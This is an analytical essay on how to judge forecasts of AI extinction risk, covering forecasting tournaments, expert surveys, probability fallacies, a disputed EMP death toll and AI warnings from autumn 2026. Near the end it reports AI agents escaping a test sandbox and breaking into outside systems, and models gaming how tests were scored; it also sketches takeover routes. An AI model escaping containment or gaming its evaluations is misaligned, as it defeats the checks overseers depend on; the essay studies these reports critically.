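
The institute also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point on average. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to find better questions, and produced 75 candidates. Good cruxes are hard to find because a sceptic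 can accept that AI has become very capable and still expect people to contain it.

### How their short-term forecasts scored

By mid-2025 the institute could check the tournament's answers to 38 questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

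The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities forecasters had assigned to the scores AI models eventually achieved on three tests.

| Test | AI result: experts' probability | AI result: superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
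| QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

On each test the experts had given the actual result two to three and a half times as much probability. If the three results were independent, the evidence in the experts' favour would multiply to

(21.4 × 25 × 43.5) / (9.3 × 7.2 × 20.1) ≈ 17.

The same advance in language models raised all three test scores, so they are not independent, and together they should count as closer to one test than to three.

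Forecasters who were more worried have also done well since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI that can outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research skills in 2025 were mostly right.

These results are a reason to trust specialists more about how quickly AI will improve. They are much less of a reason to trust them about extinction, because forecasting test scores doesn't require judging what might prevent a capable AI from causing everyone's death. Someone could be wrong about mathematics tests and still be right that governments would react to early disasters. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how worried they were about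 the long term.

Forecasts of extinction can never be scored, because nobody would be left to score them. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes one way around this. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which Tetlock is involved, asks AI forecasters about a range of harms, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of humanity. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses to see how good the forecasters are, but this helps only if small and enormous disasters have similar causes. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that none of the extinction figures is based on a validated model or method. Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises the institute's current expert panel, so he objects to this use of forecasting and not to forecasting in general.

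### What has changed since 2022

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and staff of policy think tanks, as well as 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest survey wave on catastrophic risk, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists forecast a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but were not asked about extinction. They answered for two hypothetical scenarios, one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and one in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

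| Experts' median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

On this reasoning, anyone who expected slow progress in 2022 and now expects faster progress should also raise their estimate of the danger. The fivefold difference by 2100 is still smaller than the eightfold gap between the tournament's specialists and superforecasters on extinction. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before the death toll got anywhere near 10%, whatever the speed of progress.

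The 10% can't be compared directly with the 12% from the 2022 tournament, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The 12% came from AI specialists and assumed no particular rate of progress, while LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers.

Superforecasters no longer seem optimistic about AI in general. Their median probability of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Panellists most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, where the failure chain begins. Superforecasters also expect very capable AI slightly sooner than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates for AI that beats most top professionals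 at non-physical work, assuming it comes this century, of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Their remaining disagreement about extinction must therefore be mainly about what happens after AI becomes capable.

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment stayed at 5%.

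### Percentages and "one in X"

After the tournament, the institute asked members of the public for the probability of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%, or one in 20. People who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

The questions differed in both the scale they used and the examples they gave. Before answering on the "1 in X" scale, people saw examples of improbable events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These examples encourage people to think in thousands and millions, whereas a percentage scale encourages them to think in whole numbers from 0 to 100, where 1% feels tiny. Because both changed at once, the comparison cannot show how much either contributed to the difference in answers.

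AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own 5% figure. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million, but felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can hardly be attempts to express a tiny risk. AI Impacts adds that only one study has found such an extreme effect, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable.

That reply deals well with rounding, but less well with the possibility that many people have no settled probability in mind and form one from cues in the question. If so, neither 5% nor one in 15 million reflects a belief they already held. Experts may be less susceptible to this than the public, but they are not immune. The tournament's briefing material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%.

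Other changes in wording have greatly changed experts' answers. The researchers who gave 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task gave 2116 for the automation of every occupation, though the two events sound nearly identical. Kestin and Soares adapted the AI Impacts question for their Harvard audience, whose median answer before the talk was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Part of the gap may come from the adapted question, which added the condition that development went unimpeded and offered ranges as answers, but the audience was also self-selected.

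Even a survey's organisers can misinterpret its results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that an early LEAP report presented one figure as the probability experts gave to rapid AI progress. The panel had actually estimated what percentage of its own members would choose "rapid" as the best description of events in 2030. A forecaster who was 60% sure of rapid progress, and expected everyone to recognise it, might reasonably have given an answer very different from 60%.

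Asking AI models for estimates doesn't avoid these problems. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The answers varied far less than human researchers' do, but 18% of the models' explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating a blend of published human estimates. The AI-generated forecasts in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%, may be influenced in the same way.

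### Gradual and sudden paths

None of the main published figures isolates a gradual path to extinction.

| Who answered | Outcome in the question | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.38% |
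| Worried specialists, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | The same | 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress |

The AI researchers' 5% estimate covers gradual disempowerment along with sudden takeovers, wars and engineered diseases. One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, later regretted taking part. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions mentioned extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it was still worth finding out whether most researchers took the risk seriously. Her survey can show whether they do, but not how much of the 5% belongs to each mechanism, because the researchers never had to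 distinguish between them.

The other questions could miss a gradual path altogether. A deadline of 2100 excludes a slow loss of influence that ends in extinction centuries later. LEAP's definition also requires deaths to come quickly. Suppose scarcity caused by an automated economy killed 2% of people every year, while births exactly replaced deaths from other causes. Scarcity would kill

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

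of the population in any five years, just under the threshold. Yet the population would fall from 8.2 billion to 1,000 in about 790 years. Forecasters could give LEAP's catastrophe a probability of zero and still consistently expect this.

One question in the 2023 debate covered a period long enough to include slow processes. Participants estimated the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Their estimates of the risk this century had differed more than a hundredfold, so much of their dispute may have been about how quickly AI would cause harm. But the question combined extinction with outcomes in which billions of unhappy people remain alive, and it did not separate gradual causes from sudden ones.

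Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, came closer to separating the causes. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to judge how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligent system, both of Christiano's endings, war and deliberate misuse. Christiano's "whimper" is a gradual catastrophe driven by the pursuit of easily measured goals.

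The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out. Clarke and colleagues warned that the scenarios overlapped. A war between countries whose AI had slowly displaced human judgement, for example, could fit several of them. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, their discussion of the results, they advised readers to treat the results with caution. The survey is also six years old, and its respondents worked in a field that people usually enter because they are worried about AI.

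Later work has not filled the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates 24 risks, including competitive pressure and the concentration of power, using three rounds of anonymous judgements from 272 experts. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, sufficiently large financial losses or sufficiently serious damage to democracy. The five-year horizon is also far too short for a society to drift into extinction.

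Kauk's language models were also required to select a main cause, and 88% of their answers were AI that escapes human control. Another 10% were competitive pressure, a category that included companies automating work until people depended on AI. Even if these answers were independent judgements, they would not isolate the risk of a gradual loss of control, which could fit either category.

To estimate the risk of gradual extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki count separately from catastrophes, forecasters would need to say how likely gradual disempowerment is and how likely it would then be to kill everyone, with a stated time limit for each. Multiplying figures from existing surveys cannot replace those estimates. Suppose a researcher put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 10%, and the chance that such a catastrophe would take the form of Christiano's "whimper" at 15%. Multiplying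 these gives a 1.5% chance of a gradual existential catastrophe, but that includes futures in which people permanently lose control and survive. Christiano thought the systems in that story probably wouldn't kill anyone.

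## How to tell an informed estimate from alarm driven by a story

No survey isolates the risk of a gradual path to extinction, so anyone who comes across a percentage for it has to judge the reasoning behind the number. Five questions help:

1. What exactly would happen, and by when?
2. What is the evidence for each step on the way?
3. Does the argument allow for other outcomes, and for what people would do to prevent this one?
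4. Can anyone else trace the number to a method?
5. What observation would raise or lower it?

A claim that fails all five tests may still be true, but readers have little reason to believe it beyond trust in the person making it.

### What the tests require

A warning with no definite outcome or date can never be proved wrong. Harford imagines an expert who says that the economy of Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis. The warning sounds authoritative, but the expert hasn't defined "crisis" or "soon".

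In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts loose talk about superintelligence in casual debate, but wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone makes law on the subject. He also points out that chemical weapons are rare even though blueprints for them are on the internet, and he credits laws and controls on supplies. An argument that goes straight from a blueprint to mass death leaves out those barriers.

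The severity of an outcome is not evidence that it will happen. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once extinction is on one side of a calculation, almost any sacrifice on the other side seems tolerable. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes such a calculation by a colleague who has left mathematics for AI safety. The colleague's figure of over eight million expected lives saved is correctly calculated, but it assumes that mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points.

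People disagree about whether rough probabilities are worth stating. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that AI developers put numbers on things they have no framework for estimating. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough numbers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its 1986 launch had no large trials to draw on, and NASA went ahead. People who manage risks often have only imprecise and contested judgements to work with, and doing nothing is also a choice. Such judgements are therefore worth using, as long as they are not presented as calculations.

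### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable, because the longer prediction needs everything the shorter one needs and something else as well. In symbols,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

People often think a story becomes more likely when details are added to it, a mistake called the conjunction error. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with professional forecasters. They asked some how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break, so the longer story seemed more plausible even though it was a special case of the shorter one.

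Forster's readers are in a similar position. The ban on respirators and the reliance on one power station in France make his story convincing, but a society is less likely to lose control of its machines in that specific way than to lose control of them at all.

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against treating stories as if they were past cases. A forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and divide the rest among several others, but a novelist has to describe a single outcome in full, and picks it because it makes a good story. People who begin a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* start from an outcome that wasn't chosen for how likely it was. Yudkowsky thought this also distorted the views of people who rejected the film, because they end up arguing about how far the future will differ from it and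 neglect possibilities that have nothing to do with it.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a path to extinction needs five steps. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole path has a 33% chance. If each has a 50% chance, the total falls to 3%, and at 20% it falls to 0.03%. Two people whose estimates for each step differ by a factor of four can therefore reach estimates for the whole path that differ by a factor of about a thousand.

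This arithmetic is a useful check on a gripping story, but it can also make a real danger look negligible. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, for an overall chance of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since unlikely things happen, but Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. Silver later acknowledged that he hadn't used a statistical model to get the figure.

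The same problem arises when one hidden condition affects every step. Suppose there is an even chance that a society's institutions are weak, in which case each of five harmful steps has a 90% chance, or strong, in which case each has a 10% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 3%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%,

because institutions that failed to stop the first step are probably weak and will probably fail to stop the next.

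Analysts can also underestimate a danger by considering only one route to it. If there were ten independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 3% chance, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

But the routes have to be independent. If ten versions of a takeover all require a superintelligent AI, their combined probability cannot be higher than the probability that such an AI exists.

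The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this kind of multiplication openly in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps, from the invention of sufficiently capable AI to the permanent disempowerment of humanity. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers of the same argument gave estimates from 0.00002% to at least 77%. The method lets readers see which steps people disagree about and replace Carlsmith's numbers with their own, though it doesn't produce agreement. His last step is disempowerment, so an estimate of the probability of extinction would need another step.

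### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. *Probing the Improbable* gives the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg suppose that the report has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure and makes up nearly all the danger.

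A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. One safety case for a collider had 30 steps. If each step in such an argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

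Careful experts also make such mistakes, even when they know that the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the American nuclear test Castle Bravo expected an explosion of four to eight megatons. The explosion was 15 megatons because they had overlooked how one form of lithium in the bomb would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

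The same formula lowers extremely high estimates. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Anyone using it should be much less confident than that, because the model could be wrong. Similarly, suppose an argument puts the chance of human extinction at 99%, but has a 30% chance of being unsound, and extinction would have a 5% chance if it were. The overall probability is

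0.99 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 71%.

Correcting an estimate for the chance that its underlying argument is wrong makes little difference if the estimate is moderate and the argument is reliable. The correction matters much more if the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, because what one would have believed without the argument then gets half the weight.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Ten reports that repeat one person's figure are not independent, so they provide no more support than the first. Ord and his colleagues also recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that a team of critics try to prove the danger real.

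### Nine in ten Americans

Peter Pry wrote in 2014 testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives that the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could kill nine of every ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. Pry had worked for a commission that Congress created to study such pulses.

The figure had come up six years earlier, at a House Armed Services Committee hearing on 10 July 2008. The transcript, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009), records Congressman Roscoe Bartlett describing William Forstchen's novel *One Second After*, which he had read before its publication. In the novel, a weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska and shuts down the country's infrastructure. A year later, 90% of Americans are dead and 25,000 people are still alive in New York City. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic.

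William Graham, the commission's chairman, answered, "We think that is in the correct range." His opening remarks had not included a death toll. He explained that nobody had experience of a country of 300 million people losing its infrastructure, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million.

*Popular Mechanics* later reported that the 90% had come from the novel. According to NewsBusters, Forstchen replied that he had taken it from the commission's studies of 2004 and 2008, and that his book did not appear until 2009. But Bartlett had read the book by July 2008, so the publication date doesn't settle where the number came from. Another witness, Woolsey, quoted in Power Magazine, cited estimates of two-thirds and 90% and said the commission's 2008 report dealt with them briefly. In The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a commissioner named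 Wood gives the commission's estimate as tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more". If Forstchen is right, Bartlett was asking the commission's chairman to confirm a number that Forstchen had taken from the commission.

Graham's explanation can be checked, wherever the figure began. The United States had about 31 million people in 1860, 50 million in 1880 and 76 million in 1900. If the country could support only that many people without modern infrastructure, the death rates would be 90%, 83% and 75%. Wood compared the aftermath of an attack to the 1880s, when the population was well above Graham's 30 million. The land could have fed more people in each of those years, which suggests that all three rates are too high. But Americans in 1880 had draught animals, hand tools and farming skills that most of their descendants lack.

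Graham's reasoning is also about how many people could live without modern infrastructure in the long run, whereas deaths in the first year would depend more on food stocks, repairs and help from abroad. Graham told the committee that the country could protect its most important equipment at modest cost. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that almost no such protection would work.

Engineers have tested some of the earlier steps. Bartlett said that after a powerful pulse people would have to walk everywhere unless they had an old car, and Graham said the commission's test data supported his description. But the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quoted by Lifehacker Australia, found that the results for vehicles were mild. Of the 55 cars and lorries the commission tested, six needed restarting at the highest levels of exposure, and a few more had minor faults such as blinking dashboards.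 Those tests may not cover the worst case, because Bartlett was asking about a weapon roughly four times as powerful as anything American engineers had tested their protection against.

The length of the blackout matters most. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, which is funded largely by power companies, concluded that a pulse could black out a region of several states but probably not the whole country. The National Interest defends the commission's work as more thorough than the institute's. Further tests could help resolve the disagreement over how much equipment would fail and how quickly engineers could replace it.

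The 90% figure is therefore a guess about an extremely successful attack, and no calculation published in the hearing supports it. It does not measure how likely such an attack is. A year without power across a continent could kill a great many people, but even in the novel some 30 million Americans survive, along with people in countries the pulse did not reach.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

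On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agreed that the danger was real. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of this "within the next decade".

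Other prominent people in the field soon issued their own warnings. Paul Christiano, who had described civilisation's two possible endings in 2019, said he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the possibility that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet. In November, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano told a Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

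| Warning | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None, only "could" |
| Hubinger, September | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful" |
| Amodei, September | AI agents take over much of the internet | Six to 12 months | None, only "could" |
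| Christiano, November | AI takeover | Three years | "High" |

Only Hubinger gave an outcome, a date and a number, and newspapers soon changed the date. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) brought it forward to 2030. A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) put it within "this decade", although the article itself quoted Hubinger correctly. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think it is spread evenly, but readers of the altered versions could not know that he had allowed another six years.

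Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected in the CNN report republished by Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. She said that claims that aren't falsifiable resemble religious arguments. RAND's Vermeer similarly describes forecasts of extinction as prophecies that depend on untestable assumptions in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

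They are right that waiting for the deadline would test Hubinger's number very poorly. Someone who gave extinction by September 2036 a 10% chance gave survival a 90% chance, and someone who gave extinction a 0.1% chance gave survival 99.9%. Survival would therefore favour the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

But the earlier steps in his reasoning are easier to test. In Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, Hubinger says today's models pose little risk. He worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI repeatedly improves itself, and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. His estimate should fall if AI stopped speeding up AI research, or if researchers found a reliable way to check what a model is trying to do. It should rise if models improved themselves without human help while such checks kept failing. A fuller forecast would list these results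 in advance, along with how much each would change the estimate.

One defender of the warnings, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, responded to Khlaaf's demand by describing a specific route, in which a superintelligent AI tricks someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Xing answered that making a virus is like building with Lego without instructions, because one piece out of place can ruin the result. Khlaaf added that nuclear facilities are disconnected from the public internet.

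Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that such details missed the point, because a self-improving AI would find methods that people had not imagined. His argument has some merit, since a beginner can safely predict losing to a strong chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But that prediction rests on the results of many games, and nobody has seen a superintelligent AI compete with humanity. Soares's reply means that no objection to a particular scenario can count against his conclusion. He therefore needs especially good evidence that someone will build such an AI, that its aims will be incompatible with human survival and that nobody will be able to stop it.

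Coxon said he spoke out partly because of incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits calls the incidents so far mostly security failures, which better security practices might prevent (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). Anthropic at first gave a similar explanation for three break-ins by its own models, but after finding a fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' reckless reasoning.

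Poor security and poor alignment would both make break-ins more likely, so the incidents can't show which is the main problem. They do show that AI agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce, which is an early step in Hubinger's argument. They provide much less evidence about the later steps, in which an AI resists every attempt to stop it and then kills everyone.

Christiano's November warning is easier to check than Hubinger's, because its deadline is much closer and many people would probably survive a takeover long enough to notice it. But "high" could mean 20% or 80%, and three years without a takeover would count much more against 80% than against 20%. He did name a mechanism. He thinks training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The independent evaluator METR found some support for this in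 August, when it concluded that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had mainly been trying to learn how the test was scored.

Amodei's warning has the earliest deadline, September 2027. If no such takeover of the internet has happened by then, he could still say one had been possible, since he wrote only that it could happen. Independent testers could learn more than they would by waiting if they measured whether AI agents can seize and hold computers on a closed network.

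These warnings are mostly about AI that becomes extremely capable within a few years, so they are not estimates of the risk from gradual dependence. The two dangers overlap, though, because gradual dependence would leave less power to seize for an AI that tried to take control. In the Los Angeles Times, David Krueger of the non-profit Evitable points out that people hand over more power to AI as it automates more of the economy.

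### When a warning sounds like a film

Commentators used science fiction both to support the September warnings and to dismiss them. Coxon said that AI development did not look very different from *The Terminator*, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026). The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* treated his warning as reality catching up with fictional dystopias. The Los Angeles Times used the same films to introduce its argument that AI will not wipe people out. Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry.

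Resemblance to a story would be evidence only if true warnings resembled stories more often, or less often, than false ones. In terms of odds,

odds after noticing the resemblance = odds before × P(resemblance | true) / P(resemblance | false).

Writers have imagined so many disasters that almost any warning about machines will resemble one of them, whether the warning is true or false. The probability of a resemblance is close to 1 in both cases, so finding one hardly changes the odds that the warning is true.

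H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) described atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one. A reader in 1940 would have been wrong to dismiss the idea because it came from a novel, but also wrong to trust Wells's description, in which the bombs go on exploding for days. Physicists found out what was possible by measuring how uranium atoms split.

If a claim's only source turns out to be a novelist's imagination, readers have lost a reason to believe it and should go back to what the other evidence supports. This doesn't show that the true figure is low. If Forstchen had invented his 90%, engineers would still have to find out how long the power would be off.
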